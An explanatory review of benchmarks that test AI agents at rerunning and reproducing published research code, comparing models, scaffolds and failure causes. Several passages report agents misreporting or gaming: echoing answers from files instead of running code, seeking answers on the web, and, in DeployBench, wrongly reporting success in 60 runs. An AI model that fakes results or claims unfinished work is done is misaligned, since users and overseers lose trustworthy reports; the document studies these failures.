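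Faults lower scores and shortcuts raise them, so the 95% could overstate or understate how many papers the agent really reran. An agent may well have run the code even where one of the 20 shortcuts was available. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that only the logs can settle such cases, because a final answer looks the same however the agent obtained it. The shortcuts it lists include agents "reproducing" figures by reading text files instead of running the scripts, which is the echoing that RECLAIM's judge tries to catch.

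Agents can also look for shortcuts on the web. In 2024, GPT-4o could not find a list of required packages for one task and repeatedly tried to open the paper's page on Code Ocean, which might have listed them. These attempts failed only because the page needed JavaScript, which the agent's browsing tool could not run. Siegel and colleagues have since blocked the site in their testing software.

The team found a few faults only because several agents failed the same task without any visible mistake. In one case, the team's original three runs had all given the same answer, but two more runs showed that it varied by chance. Another answer depended on the version of Python. The authors had used 3.6, but an agent was likely to install 3.12.

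To make CORE-Bench v1.1, Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks from CORE-Bench, edited 15 and added 10. The new version has 39 tasks: 13 from computer science, 10 from the social sciences and 16 from medicine. They also changed the grader to accept unrounded answers and tiny numerical differences.

### Scores on the corrected version

Nadgir and colleagues tested 20 combinations of model, scaffold and settings on v1.1. Opus 4.6 in CORE-Agent solved all 39 tasks. They describe the next four agents as tied at 38 tasks (97.4%), but their results table lists a fifth with the same score. All five used OpenAI models in Codex CLI.

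First and second place differ by one task, which is too little to rank the agents. The 95% confidence interval is 91% to 100% for the perfect score and 87% to 99.5% for the others. CORE-Agent also had five hours per task, while the other scaffolds had 45 minutes. Five of Claude Code's seven failures across its two models were timeouts, so the longer limit may have helped CORE-Agent reach its perfect score.

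The choice of scaffold still matters a great deal further down the table. OpenCode, used in the next comparison, is an open-source scaffold that works with models from different companies.

| Model | Its developer's scaffold | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |

CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4. Reasoning settings differ somewhat between the columns, but GPT-5.4 scored 44 points lower in CORE-Agent than in Codex CLI with the same setting. Opus 4.6's perfect score in CORE-Agent is also evidence against the earlier suggestion that the scaffold's instructions hold back stronger models in general. GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent but solved each of them in at least one other scaffold.

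Part of the explanation is how agents find the answer. In Codex CLI, GPT-5.4 almost always took it from text or numbers, and read it from an image of a plot in only 1% of attempts. In CORE-Agent, it read the answer from a plot in 56% of attempts. Answers read from plots were correct 93% of the time when the original code had run cleanly, but only about half the time when agents had given up on that code.

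Two scaffolds can also reach the same score by solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but Nadgir and colleagues found that its outcome depended on the scaffold in 12 of the 39 tasks. With the right scaffold for each task, the model would have scored 100%.

Even updating an agent's scaffold can change the result. GPT-5.1's accuracy was about 40% higher in Codex CLI version 0.122 than in version 0.130.0. In the newer version, the agent ran about two thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text, which suggests that it was stopping early. A model's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scaffold and version it used.

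### Tasks from other fields

Developers can tune an agent to a benchmark's conventions, such as its file layout or answer format, without making it better at rerunning code in general. To check for this, Nadgir and colleagues assembled 19 tasks, mostly from fields that CORE-Bench does not cover: ten from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. They tested 12 versions of Codex CLI, varying the OpenAI model, its reasoning effort and how many helper agents it could start. Scores ranged from 84% to 100%. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting solved all 19 tasks.

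The change of field therefore did little harm, though 19 tasks are not many, and the confidence interval for even a perfect score extends down to 83%. The way the team built the set may also have slightly inflated these agents' scores. After the 12 agents had run, the team examined the tasks the agents had failed and removed five more for errors. Removing broken tasks is reasonable, but checking only failed tasks can only raise the scores of the agents that failed them, and it misses any task that agents passed for the wrong reason.

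Agents now rerun packages from the social sciences and economics on a larger scale. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 solved 93.4% of 221 tasks from 54 papers. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) ran their workflow on 4,452 economics packages and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices.

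### Consistency and confidence

Someone who wants to rerun one paper needs to know whether an agent would succeed again on the same task, as well as its average accuracy. In 2024, agents often failed to repeat a success. GPT-4o in CORE-Agent solved 10 of the 45 hard tasks in a single run. Over three runs, it solved 14 at least once but only 4 every time.

Nadgir and colleagues repeated this kind of test with five OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, running each five more times in Codex CLI. The most accurate model was also the most consistent, both in which tasks it solved and in how much text it processed. For the first of these, some of the link is simple arithmetic. If an agent solves every task with probability *p*, two runs give the same verdict on a task with probability

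*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

which is 75% when *p* is 0.85 and 94% when it is 0.97. An agent that nearly always succeeds has little room to be inconsistent.

The agents were much worse at judging their own work. At the end of each attempt, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was in its answer. The average confidence was 32.1%, but the agents passed 93% of the time.

Agents stated lower confidence when more of their commands failed, but the number of failed commands had no relation to the outcome. This makes sense for rerunning, where a crash and a repair are a normal part of a successful attempt, as in the AUC task. No agent's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, so a user cannot save effort by checking only the reruns that the agent doubts.

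RECLAIM found the opposite error, overconfidence, but it tested different models on different tasks, and its agents had to declare an outcome rather than state a probability.

### Papers already known to run

In *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?*, Siegel and colleagues chose papers from Code Ocean because papers there were likely to be reproducible, then dropped any whose results they could not obtain on their own computers. This was a sensible way to test agents, because a failure on a working package is usually the agent's fault. But it means that an agent's score, even if it is 100%, does not estimate how many published papers the agent could rerun. When Arvan and colleagues picked eight language-processing papers at random, they got only two to work.

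The selection also removed several difficulties common elsewhere. Every project has a README and clearly labelled results, needs only a fairly simple command, and takes up less than 10 gigabytes. In the 2026 tests, tasks that needed a graphics processor ran on a single Nvidia T4, a small processor from 2018. A 45-minute limit excludes most serious training runs, and the questions cover a few selected outputs rather than all of a paper's experiments.

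Two thirds of the 39 tasks in v1.1 of the benchmark come from medicine and the social sciences rather than machine learning, and 21 are in R, a statistics language that machine learning researchers seldom use.

The answer key comes from running the code, not from the paper. If a table in the paper contains a misprint, or the authors changed their code after writing it, an agent can answer every question correctly without anyone learning that the published number is wrong. Human teams that compared code with papers had less success. Siegel and colleagues looked at 28 papers from the 2022 Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge that had both code and data available, and found that participants had completely reproduced 18. In six cases, participants could not fully reproduce the results even after corresponding with the authors.

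## Getting the software environment to work

Siegel and colleagues kept a paper in CORE-Bench only if its code ran on their own computers. Most released code has not been checked this way. To run it, someone first has to rebuild its software environment by installing compatible versions of the programming language, packages, system libraries and drivers it needs.

Agents meet most of their obstacles during setup. Nadgir and colleagues counted 122 blockers in 25 sessions in which GPT-5.4 reproduced results from machine learning and social science papers, with a person available to help. Of these, 74 arose during setup, 40 while the code was running and 8 while the agent was extracting or reporting results.

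### Why old code fails on a new machine

Research code usually stops working because the software around it has changed. If the authors' instructions list a package without a version number (an "unpinned" package), anyone who follows them three years later gets a version that the authors never tested, and its functions may have new names or take different inputs. The package may also depend on a system library that the authors installed long ago and forgot to mention. Their scripts may refer to a folder that exists only on their computer. The new machine may also have a different type of processor, for which nobody has published a prebuilt copy of the package.

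One fault can hide the next, since a program that can't load its packages never gets as far as opening a file. A sensible order of diagnosis starts with the machine, which limits the available versions of everything else, and ends with the authors' own scripts:

1. Processor and drivers. The installer finds no matching version of a package, or starts compiling one that it would normally download. Sometimes the installation works, but the program then stops with an "undefined symbol" error or PyTorch can't find the GPU.
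2. Language version. Many packages fail at once, or the language itself crashes. In one of the 25 sessions, R exhausted an internal memory area called the C stack, and the problem went away when the agent switched to the older version of R specified in the README.
3. System libraries. A package stops while compiling because a header file is missing, or it installs and then fails to load. The repair usually goes through the operating system's package manager, not through Python or R.
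4. Package versions. The program crashes while loading a package, before it reaches the authors' own calculations. Version 3.9 of nltk, a language-processing toolkit, stopped one script this way, and GPT-5.4 replaced it with version 3.8.1.
5. Changed interfaces. The program starts, then stops at a particular call because a function no longer exists or no longer accepts one of its inputs. Either an older version of the package or a small edit to the call will fix this.
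6. Paths. The error is "no such file" or "permission denied", next to a folder name from someone else's computer. In one CORE-Bench task, GPT-5.4 redirected a script's input and output folders and left the rest of it alone.

Some environment faults produce no error message. In one RECLAIM run described by Salunkhe and colleagues, incompatible versions of two robot-simulation packages caused the data conversion program to write bad training data. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had already trained a model on that data when it found the fault, and it used the rest of its budget on the problem.

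Installing one package can also replace a working version of another. When Muse Spark 1.2 installed the code for a forecasting model, the installer replaced its GPU version of PyTorch with a CPU-only version. The change appeared as one line among dozens in the log. The agent noticed the problem because it checked for the GPU again right after the installation.

A shell can return a success code even when a program has crashed. MiniMax-M2.7 launched a training program that crashed because it could not write to a cache folder. The agent had chained the program to a second command that saved its output, and a shell normally returns only the last command's exit code, so the code indicated success. The agent found the error by reading the log.

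### Two repairs, step by step

The path in the previous section's PyTorch crash belongs to a socket, the kind of file that the script's 16 helper processes used to exchange messages. A socket's path is limited to 108 bytes. Python typically adds about 32 characters to the temporary folder's path, which leaves about 75 bytes for the folder itself. A short path such as /tmp fits easily, but the path to a folder deep inside an agent's workspace may be too long.

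The script needs no socket when the number of helpers is set to zero. GPT-5.4 found this fix in both Codex CLI and OpenCode, and Claude Opus 4.6 found it in Claude Code and OpenCode. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.6 lowered the number before the script had crashed.

The agent still needs to check whether reducing the number of helpers changes the result. When a program only tests a finished model, the number of helpers normally affects only speed. In training, it can also change the run slightly, because each helper draws its own random numbers for steps such as cropping pictures. Moving the temporary folder to a shorter path would have avoided the crash and kept all 16 helpers.

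Software is harder to install on less common processors. RECLAIM ran on Nvidia GH200 machines, whose main processors use the ARM design (aarch64) rather than the x86 design found in most servers. Python packages with compiled parts usually come as wheels, files built in advance for one type of processor, and several research packages had no wheel for aarch64. Salunkhe and colleagues identified build and dependency failures as the main problem in 24 of their 400 runs: 11 by MiniMax-M2.7, eight by Qwen3.6-27B, four by Muse Spark 1.2 and one by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Eight of the 11 MiniMax-M2.7 failures were on papers with code, data and weights available, and missing wheels caused five of those eight.

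DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran into the same gaps and got past them, most impressively with CQ-DINO, a program that detects objects in pictures. The target for CQ-DINO was an average precision of 46.3%.

1. The computer-vision package mmcv failed to load, with an "undefined symbol" error. The agent compiled it from source on the machine itself.
2. The detector then worked through all the test pictures, but the scoring program exceeded the job's 100-gigabyte memory limit and the system killed it. The agent rescued 8.9 million saved detections from a temporary folder, so it didn't have to run the detector again.
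3. It traced the memory use to a table with an entry for every pair of picture and category, 396 million in all.
4. It wrote a wrapper that passed the categories to the authors' scorer 500 at a time. On a subset of 3,000 pictures, the wrapper and the original scorer gave exactly the same results.
5. On the full set, the wrapper gave 46.3%.

The judge still graded the attempt as not reproduced, because the target's configuration described training the detector and the agent had tested the authors' trained weights instead. This seems harsh, since RECLAIM's agents never see the configuration and the benchmark lists the paper as having weights available. The environment repair worked, and the agent had good evidence that it did.

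It was less careful with a paper that needed vLLM, a package for running language models quickly, which also had no aarch64 wheel. The agent wrote its own substitute, checked it on a single example and used it for the result. The judge disqualified the attempt. A substitute that goes wrong on one question in ten would pass a check on one example 90% of the time, but would pass a check on 30 examples only about 4% of the time. If the original package can't run at all, another check is to see whether the substitute reproduces the paper's baseline score, as a faithful one should.

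In a third run, such a check found the cause of a failure. DeepSeek-V4-Flash replaced a language model's attention routine with PyTorch's own, and the training loss became NaN (not a number). The agent compared the two routines on a small input and found that "true" marked words the model could use in one routine and words it had to ignore in the other. After the agent reversed the markers, the outputs agreed to within 0.001, and it went ahead with training.

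### How 56 CORE-Bench runs failed

Nadgir and colleagues also used a language model to classify the 56 failures in 390 runs on CORE-Bench v1.1. The runs combined three models with four scaffolds.

| Root cause | Claude Code | Codex CLI | OpenCode | CORE-Agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong metric or calculation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 18 |
| Timeout after repeated failed fixes | 3 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 14 |
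| Gave up without an answer | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Dependency failure | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Answer from an image or the web | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Timeout from a slow process | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Precision or rounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong answer format | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All failures | 7 | 3 | 20 | 26 | 56 |
| Runs | 78 | 78 | 117 | 117 | 390 |

In OpenCode, 19 of the 20 failures were dependency failures, timeouts after repeated failed fixes, or runs in which the agent gave up. CORE-Agent's runs more often ended in a wrong answer, probably in part because it had a longer time limit. The mix of models also differs between columns. GPT-5.4 accounts for 19 of CORE-Agent's 26 failures, while Claude Code ran only Claude models and Codex CLI ran only GPT-5.4.

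Environment problems caused more than the six failures labeled "dependency failure". One task was to measure how well a method groups drugs by their effects. In CORE-Agent, Claude Opus 4.5 could not load a package that connects R to Java, so it used a simpler calculation that skipped a preparation step, and got the wrong value. In Claude Code, the same model could not compile another R package because system headers were missing, so it wrote its own version of the analysis, which prepared the data differently and also gave the wrong value. In OpenCode, the model resolved the version conflicts one by one, ran the paper's full analysis and passed.

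### Repairing the code or rewriting it

Agents succeeded in 95.2% of the 269 runs in which they found the cause of a problem and fixed it, and in 67.8% of the 59 runs in which they abandoned the authors' code and wrote their own. Agents using the Codex CLI scaffold made targeted fixes in 82% of runs, compared with 49% for those using CORE-Agent.

Task difficulty alone could produce such a gap, because an agent is more likely to give up on code that is hard to repair. Nadgir and colleagues therefore looked at the 26 tasks on which some runs used a fix and others a rewrite. The success rates were 96% with a fix and 68% with a rewrite, almost the same as before, so differences between tasks seem to explain little of the gap.

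Differences between agents may explain more of the 27-point gap. A poor combination of model and scaffold could lead to both more rewrites and more failures, and comparing runs on the same task doesn't remove that effect. Agents also tend to rewrite code after their repairs have failed, so many of the runs with rewrites were already going badly. And a run counts as a targeted fix only if the agent diagnosed the cause, which is a large part of solving the problem. An experiment that randomly assigned agents to repair or rewrite would settle how much repairing helps, but no one has run one yet. The benefit is probably real but smaller than 27 points.

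A better reason to prefer repairs is that rewriting the analysis turns a rerun into a reimplementation, so a matching number no longer shows that the authors' code produces it. A small substitute for a missing package can sometimes avoid a rewrite. On the same drug task, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode could not install a required package, so it wrote a stand-in that defined only the one data type needed to open the files. It then ran the authors' full analysis and got the right answer.

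### Tests of setup since 2024

The first benchmark for setting up and running research code was *SUPER* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI. Its 45 main tasks come from little-known language-processing projects, with a median of 14 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub. A typical task is to train a small model, often on data the original project never used, and report a score that matches an expert's to within 0.01. The best agent, GPT-4o in a scaffold called SWE-Agent, solved 16.3% of the tasks.

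The researchers also cut the experts' solutions into 152 smaller problems, and GPT-4o solved 46.1% of these. Accuracy depended strongly on the kind of problem:

| Problem | Solved |
|---|---|
| Making GPU code run on an ordinary processor | 73% |
| Fixing other errors | 61% |
| Installing dependencies | 54% |
| Running the final step and reporting the result | 43% |
| Setting the experiment's configuration | 38% |
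| Preparing the data | 27% |

Agents did best when an error message identified the fault. They did worse when they had to read the code to learn how it worked, and they often invented settings that a script did not have. Modest weaknesses at each step also compound, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing each of three steps finishes only one task in eight.

Other early scores were also low. On EnvBench (2025), which covers general software, the best method configured 6.69% of 329 Python projects and 29.47% of 665 projects in Java and related languages. SetupBench (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gives an agent a bare Linux sandbox and an open-source project, then runs a fixed command to check the setup. Neither benchmark covers GPU drivers or old code that needs repair.

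The Allen Institute has since made SUPER part of AstaBench, a larger set of research tasks. The institute's *AstaBench update* (April 30, 2026) ranks GPT-5.5 first in the category for writing and running code and reports that the top scores in that category have risen substantially since August 2025. It gives no separate score for SUPER, so there is no newer figure to compare directly with the 16.3%.

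### Where setup still defeats agents

Setup has become a minor cause of failure for the best agents on recent Python or R projects with a clearly stated target. None of Codex CLI's 78 runs in the table of failures ended in a dependency failure or a series of failed fixes. Even in RECLAIM, which used weaker models and unusual processors, build and dependency problems were the main cause of failure in only 6% of runs.

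Agents do much worse when they have to start from a bare machine. *ResearchEnvBench* (2026) tests setup on 44 recent machine learning projects, nearly all of which can use a GPU, but it supplies the GPU drivers. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) has 51 tasks from research in AI, computer systems and other sciences, each starting on a new Linux machine without GPU drivers. The agent has 10 to 60 minutes to set up the software. A hidden program then runs a short version of one of the paper's experiments, for example by training a model for one pass through the data. All five models tested used the same scaffold, OpenHands.

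| Model | All 51 tasks | 10 older projects | 41 newer projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.0% | 40.0% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.1% | 30.0% | 51.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 27.5% | 20.0% | 29.3% |
| Grok-4.20 | 11.8% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 7.8% | 0.0% | 9.8% |

Old code is hard to get working when the agent has to write new code as well as install an older package. SILT, a data-storage system from 2011, relies on parts of a library that later versions removed. GPT-5.4-Mini changed some names and paths, got stuck and honestly reported a partial result. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file that translated the old calls into modern ones, edited eight other files and passed. Five of the 10 older projects needed compatibility repairs, compared with three of the 41 newer ones. The five tasks that involved building a custom Linux kernel, the core of the operating system,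 were also harder than most, with an average success rate across models of 24%, compared with 20% on the older projects and 29% on all 51 tasks.

All five models failed the same 19 tasks, each of which combined at least two kinds of problem. For example, a 2014 image generation project needed an old version of the machine learning library Theano, a GPU toolkit missing from the machine, and a particular revision of another package.

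GPT-5.3-Codex scored 51% on DeployBench but solved 38 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Bench v1.1. Missing drivers, short time limits and a different scaffold probably all contributed to the gap. Another difference is that a CORE-Bench agent has to report a number from the paper's code, which forces it to run the experiment, whereas a DeployBench agent has to decide for itself when the environment is ready.

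In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent chose to stop, and in 60 of those it wrongly reported success. With AdaLoRA, a method for fine-tuning language models by training few parameters, GPT-5.3-Codex tested the AdaLoRA package on a toy model and declared the setup complete. The paper's experiment crashed at once because another package was missing. Wang and colleagues treat this as a failure of judgement, but their instructions asked only for "a simple test". Instructions to run a few steps of that specific experiment would probably have exposed the missing package.

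A better scaffold may remove some of the remaining failures. *EnvAgent* (November 2026) describes a system of several agents that plans a project's dependencies, writes build instructions and repairs them after each failed run. On average, the system built working environments for 43.5 of 54 projects and research artifacts, compared with 23.5 for Codex and Claude Code using matched models. The same team designed the system and the test, so the advantage may be smaller on projects that others choose.

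## How success falls when weights or code are missing

A working environment is enough only if the authors released everything else. In RECLAIM, which Salunkhe and colleagues published in September 2026, the best agent for each kind of work reproduced 41% of the papers that came with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights and 15% of those without code.

Salunkhe and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Muse Spark 1.2, Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. They left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of their cost, so these are not the rates of the strongest models available.

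### The 100 papers

Salunkhe and colleagues started the benchmark with a random sample of 1,000 NeurIPS 2025 papers. They used MiniMax-M2.7 to identify each paper's central claim and try to open its code, data and weights. Anything behind a paywall, a sign-up form or a permission request counted as unavailable, which is stricter than looking for a link in the paper. They then checked 200 of the suitable papers by hand, dropped those that needed a paid service, and kept 100.

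| Kind of work | What the authors released | Papers | Average computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning | Code, data and weights | 34 | 4.2 H100-hours |
| Retraining | Code and data, but no weights | 33 | 11.5 H100-hours |
| Reimplementing | Data, but no code | 33 | 19.1 H100-hours |

An H100-hour is one hour of computing on one Nvidia H100 processor. Salunkhe and colleagues had to work out most of the estimates behind the averages themselves, because only 20 of the 100 papers gave enough detail to read the figure directly. Each paper's budget was the smallest of 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours that covered its estimate. The budgets totaled more than twice the estimated need.

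The three groups are equal in size so that their success rates are about equally precise. If the sample had matched the conference's proportions, only about a dozen of the 100 papers would have lacked code.

Each agent tried each paper once, and the judge described earlier graded the attempts.

### Success by agent

| Agent | Rerunning | Retraining | Reimplementing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 (41%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 4 of 33 (12%) |
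| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 of 34 (26%) | 9 of 33 (27%) | 5 of 33 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 (15%) | 6 of 33 (18%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 (9%) | 5 of 33 (15%) | 2 of 33 (6%) |
| All four | 31 of 136 (23%) | 29 of 132 (22%) | 13 of 132 (10%) |

The fall from 41% to 15% compares two different agents: DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was best at rerunning, and Muse Spark 1.2, which was best at reimplementing. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worse without weights and worse again without code. Muse Spark 1.2 did equally well with and without weights, and the two weaker agents did slightly better without them. Across all four agents, missing weights made almost no difference to the success rate, but missing code more than halved it.

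With so few papers in each group, most of the differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 41% runs from about 26% to 58%. Salunkhe and colleagues compared pairs of the model's success rates by dividing the difference by its standard error to get *z*. A *z* above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. They got 2.7 for rerunning against reimplementing, but only 1.2 for rerunning against retraining. The same calculation for Muse Spark 1.2 gives 1.1 for rerunning against reimplementing, so its decline might not be real.

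The papers without code also had larger experiments, which could explain some of the fall in success. Twelve papers needed more than 32 H100-hours; eight lacked code and four lacked weights. The agents made 48 attempts at these twelve papers and succeeded once. Excluding them, the overall success rates are 23% for rerunning, 24% or 25% for retraining and 12% or 13% for reimplementing, depending on whether the one success was in retraining or reimplementing. Missing code still roughly halves the success rate, so the size of the experiments is not the main reason for the fall.

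Memorisation might also exaggerate the effect of missing code. All four models came out after the papers, so they may have seen the released code in training, and a fix that an agent remembered would count as a success. Agents couldn't get this help with papers whose code was never released. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that a memorised setup often would not have worked on their unusual machines, but they can't rule out the effect.

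### Why having the weights helped so little

Testing a finished model was not much easier than training one, partly because the weights online are not always the ones that produced the published number. Agents measured the wrong artifact, such as another version of the model or another part of the data, in 18 of 136 rerunning attempts and 9 of 132 retraining attempts. For seven papers, a setting in the model's released description or configuration differs from the one in the paper.

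DeepSeek-V4-Flash avoided this mistake with TabDPT, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. TabDPT's current code downloads newer weights than the paper used. The agent went back through the project's releases to version 1.1.14, the last one that loads the paper's weights and includes the authors' evaluation script. The script then crashed on five of the 72 classification datasets, all with more than ten categories, because one function returned an array with an extra dimension. The agent patched the function and tested it on all five datasets. Its four results came within 0.002 of the paper's, and the attempt used 4 of the 32 H100-hours available.

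An agent that trains the model itself can't download the wrong weights, but its results vary more by chance. Agents ran the right experiment but missed the tolerance in 37 of 132 retraining attempts, compared with 24 of 136 rerunning attempts. These extra misses roughly offset the mistakes that retraining avoids.

Agents ran a sound experiment far more often than they reproduced the published result. A score of 6 out of 10 from the judge means that the agent measured the right quantity by a sound process, even if its result clearly missed. In retraining, Muse Spark 1.2 scored at least 6 on 23 of 33 papers and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 22, and each fully reproduced nine. MiniMax-M2.7 scored at least 6 on only nine papers but fully reproduced five. The stronger agents were much better at getting a proper experiment to run, but only somewhat better at recovering the number. A working pipeline is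 valuable to someone who wants to build on a method, but a partial result does little to show whether the published number is right.

### What went wrong

A language model read the log of each attempt and labelled the main reason for its outcome. In the table, "stronger" means DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2 together, and "weaker" means Qwen3.6-27B and MiniMax-M2.7. Each pair made 200 attempts.

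| Label | Stronger | Weaker | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced | 49 | 23 | 72 |
| Ran the right experiment, outside tolerance | 53 | 23 | 76 |
| Wrote the method but never checked it | 20 | 43 | 63 |
| Ran the wrong experiment | 19 | 27 | 46 |
| Measured the wrong artifact | 21 | 17 | 38 |
| Ended before producing a number | 6 | 25 | 31 |
| Build or dependency failure | 5 | 19 | 24 |
| Never launched an experiment | 7 | 6 | 13 |
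| Reported a number from the authors' files | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| No label | 16 | 12 | 28 |

(The judge accepted 73 attempts, one of which carries the label for a wrong artifact.)

The most common outright mistake was to write a method and never compare any part of it with a number in the paper. This happened in 63 attempts, 38 of them on papers without code. MiniMax-M2.7 made the mistake with a paper whose new method reaches 65.9% accuracy and whose baseline, the standard method it improves on, reaches 61.4%. The agent's version of the baseline scored 54.2%, so something was already wrong before the agent tried the new method, perhaps in the data or the training program. The agent continued anyway, and its version of the new method reached 40.8%.

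An agent can check its work by reproducing the paper's baseline first, since the baseline is usually in the same table as the target result and is simpler to implement than the new method. There is no point in running the new method until the baseline matches the published figure. Once it does, the agent can look for any remaining fault in the new part.

In 46 attempts, 24 of them on papers without code, the agent ran a different experiment from the one it had to reproduce. For example, one paper compares methods for finding the parts of a language model responsible for a particular behaviour. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose one method before writing any code because it was "the cleanest to implement", and never tested the method in the target. Some of the 46 are more debatable, such as the CQ-DINO attempt described earlier, in which the same agent tested the authors' weights instead of training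 the model.

The stronger agents had fewer unchecked methods, wrong experiments, build failures, and attempts that ended before producing a number, but they measured the wrong artifact no less often. A likely reason is that a program that loads the wrong weights still runs normally and prints a plausible score. To catch the error, the agent has to suspect a problem and compare the download with the paper, and programming skill doesn't help much with that.

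However, two agents on each side are too few to show that strength is the cause, and some of these differences may be specific to particular models. Qwen3.6-27B accounts for 19 of the 31 attempts that ended before producing a number, and MiniMax-M2.7 accounts for 27 of the 63 unchecked methods. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most successful agent, left 13 methods unchecked, only three fewer than Qwen3.6-27B.

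The stronger agents also missed the tolerance more often after running the right experiment, 53 times compared with 23 for the weaker agents. This is a kind of progress, because an agent can only fail this way after getting past all the other problems.

Salunkhe and colleagues also found that the agent ran the paper's own main script in 58 of the 73 successful attempts (79%) and 160 of the 299 labelled failures (54%). Part of this gap arises because attempts on papers without code had no such script to run, and they failed more often. Without those attempts, the figures are about 97% for successes and between 77% and 89% for failures. Running the script still looks like a good idea, but it is common in failures too.

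Small trial runs predicted success only weakly, appearing in 62% of successful attempts and 49% of failed ones. A trial run shows that a program doesn't crash, but it doesn't show whether the program implements the method faithfully. When successful agents had to rebuild part of a method, they checked that part against a number in the paper before using much computing time.

### Unused computing time

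Agents seldom ran out of computing time. A failed attempt used 29% of its budget on average. If all the hours are added together, the four agents spent 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours available to them, or 18.5%. The second figure is lower because agents used the smallest share of the largest budgets:

| Budget per paper | Papers | Share used |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100-hours | 59 | 34.7% |
| 32 H100-hours | 29 | 25.5% |
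| 96 H100-hours | 12 | 6.2% |

The estimated compute for each experiment is a better guide to whether an agent stopped too soon than the time it left unused, because the budgets were generous. The 12 largest experiments should take about 54 H100-hours each on average, and the smallest of them 32.4, but the agents averaged about six per attempt. They spent about 286 H100-hours across all 48 attempts at these papers, so at most eight attempts can have used 32.4 or more. If the estimates are roughly right, the other 40 or more never ran the experiment at full size, so it is no surprise that only one attempt succeeded.

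More hours would therefore not have helped most of these attempts. Some had already gone wrong, and others stopped for reasons unrelated to the GPU budget. An attempt also ended if the agent reached 300 rounds of commands or its log grew too long for the model to read. But agents often chose to stop. After missing the target in the SVAMP attempt described earlier, MiniMax-M2.7 considered a second experiment on the full test set, which it estimated would take 2.1 H100-hours. It had 31 left, but it submitted its existing result because the experiment would use some of its remaining budget.

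An agent that fails to match a published result is sometimes right to stop. If it keeps retraining with new seeds until one run falls within the tolerance, it has selected a lucky result, which is worse than honestly reporting a failure. It would make better use of the time by checking the baseline, or by doing a few extra runs to measure the spread and reporting all of them.

Agents also stop early in other work. Salunkhe and colleagues cite MirrorCode, a 2026 benchmark in which agents rebuild whole programs by observing how the originals behave. In that benchmark, 97.4% of runs ended before the agent had used half of its token budget, the amount of text it was allowed to read and write. Agents submitted their programs once the visible tests passed.

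A MirrorCode agent stops when it has reason to think it has finished, even if it later fails hidden tests. A RECLAIM agent, by contrast, has the target number and can often tell that it has missed it, so passing a visible test can't explain why it stops. It may have run out of ideas, or it may treat the miss as a finding to report.

Tight limits on computing time can still cause agents to fail. NatureBench, a benchmark based on papers from the Nature journals, gives agents four hours for every task, whatever its size. Its developers attribute 24.4% of failed runs to a lack of time or budget.

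### An estimate for the whole conference

RECLAIM has far more papers without code than the conference does, so its overall success rates do not apply to NeurIPS as a whole. Weighting the rate for each kind of work by its share of the conference (33%, 44% and 13%, as given earlier) corrects this. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash this gives

(0.33 × 41% + 0.44 × 27% + 0.13 × 12%) / 0.90 ≈ 30%

Dividing by 0.90 excludes the 10% of papers that belong to none of the three groups. The same method gives about 25% for Muse Spark 1.2. The small number of papers alone gives the DeepSeek-V4-Flash estimate a standard error of about five percentage points, so anything from 20% to 40% is plausible.

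The 30% probably also overstates how much of the conference's work the agent could reproduce, because the benchmark tests only the least demanding suitable experiment in each paper and leaves out papers where even that experiment needs more than 96 H100-hours or a paid service. The shares of 33%, 44% and 13% come from software that could not fully check 313 of the original 1,000 papers, and people checked its decisions only for the 200 papers in the final pool.

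The highest possible score is also unclear, because nobody has reproduced the same 100 papers by hand on the same machines. Some results may be impossible for anyone to reproduce because the paper is wrong or leaves out something essential. A rate of 30% would be much more impressive if careful people could reproduce only half of the papers than if they could reproduce nearly all of them.

### Removing code from the same paper

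RECLAIM compares papers that have code with papers that don't, and the two groups may differ in other ways. AutoExperiment, another benchmark that Salunkhe and colleagues describe, is a cleaner test because it removes more and more functions, up to five at a time, from the working code of a single paper. The agent gets the paper, the remaining code and the command that runs the experiment. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiment and reproduce the result.

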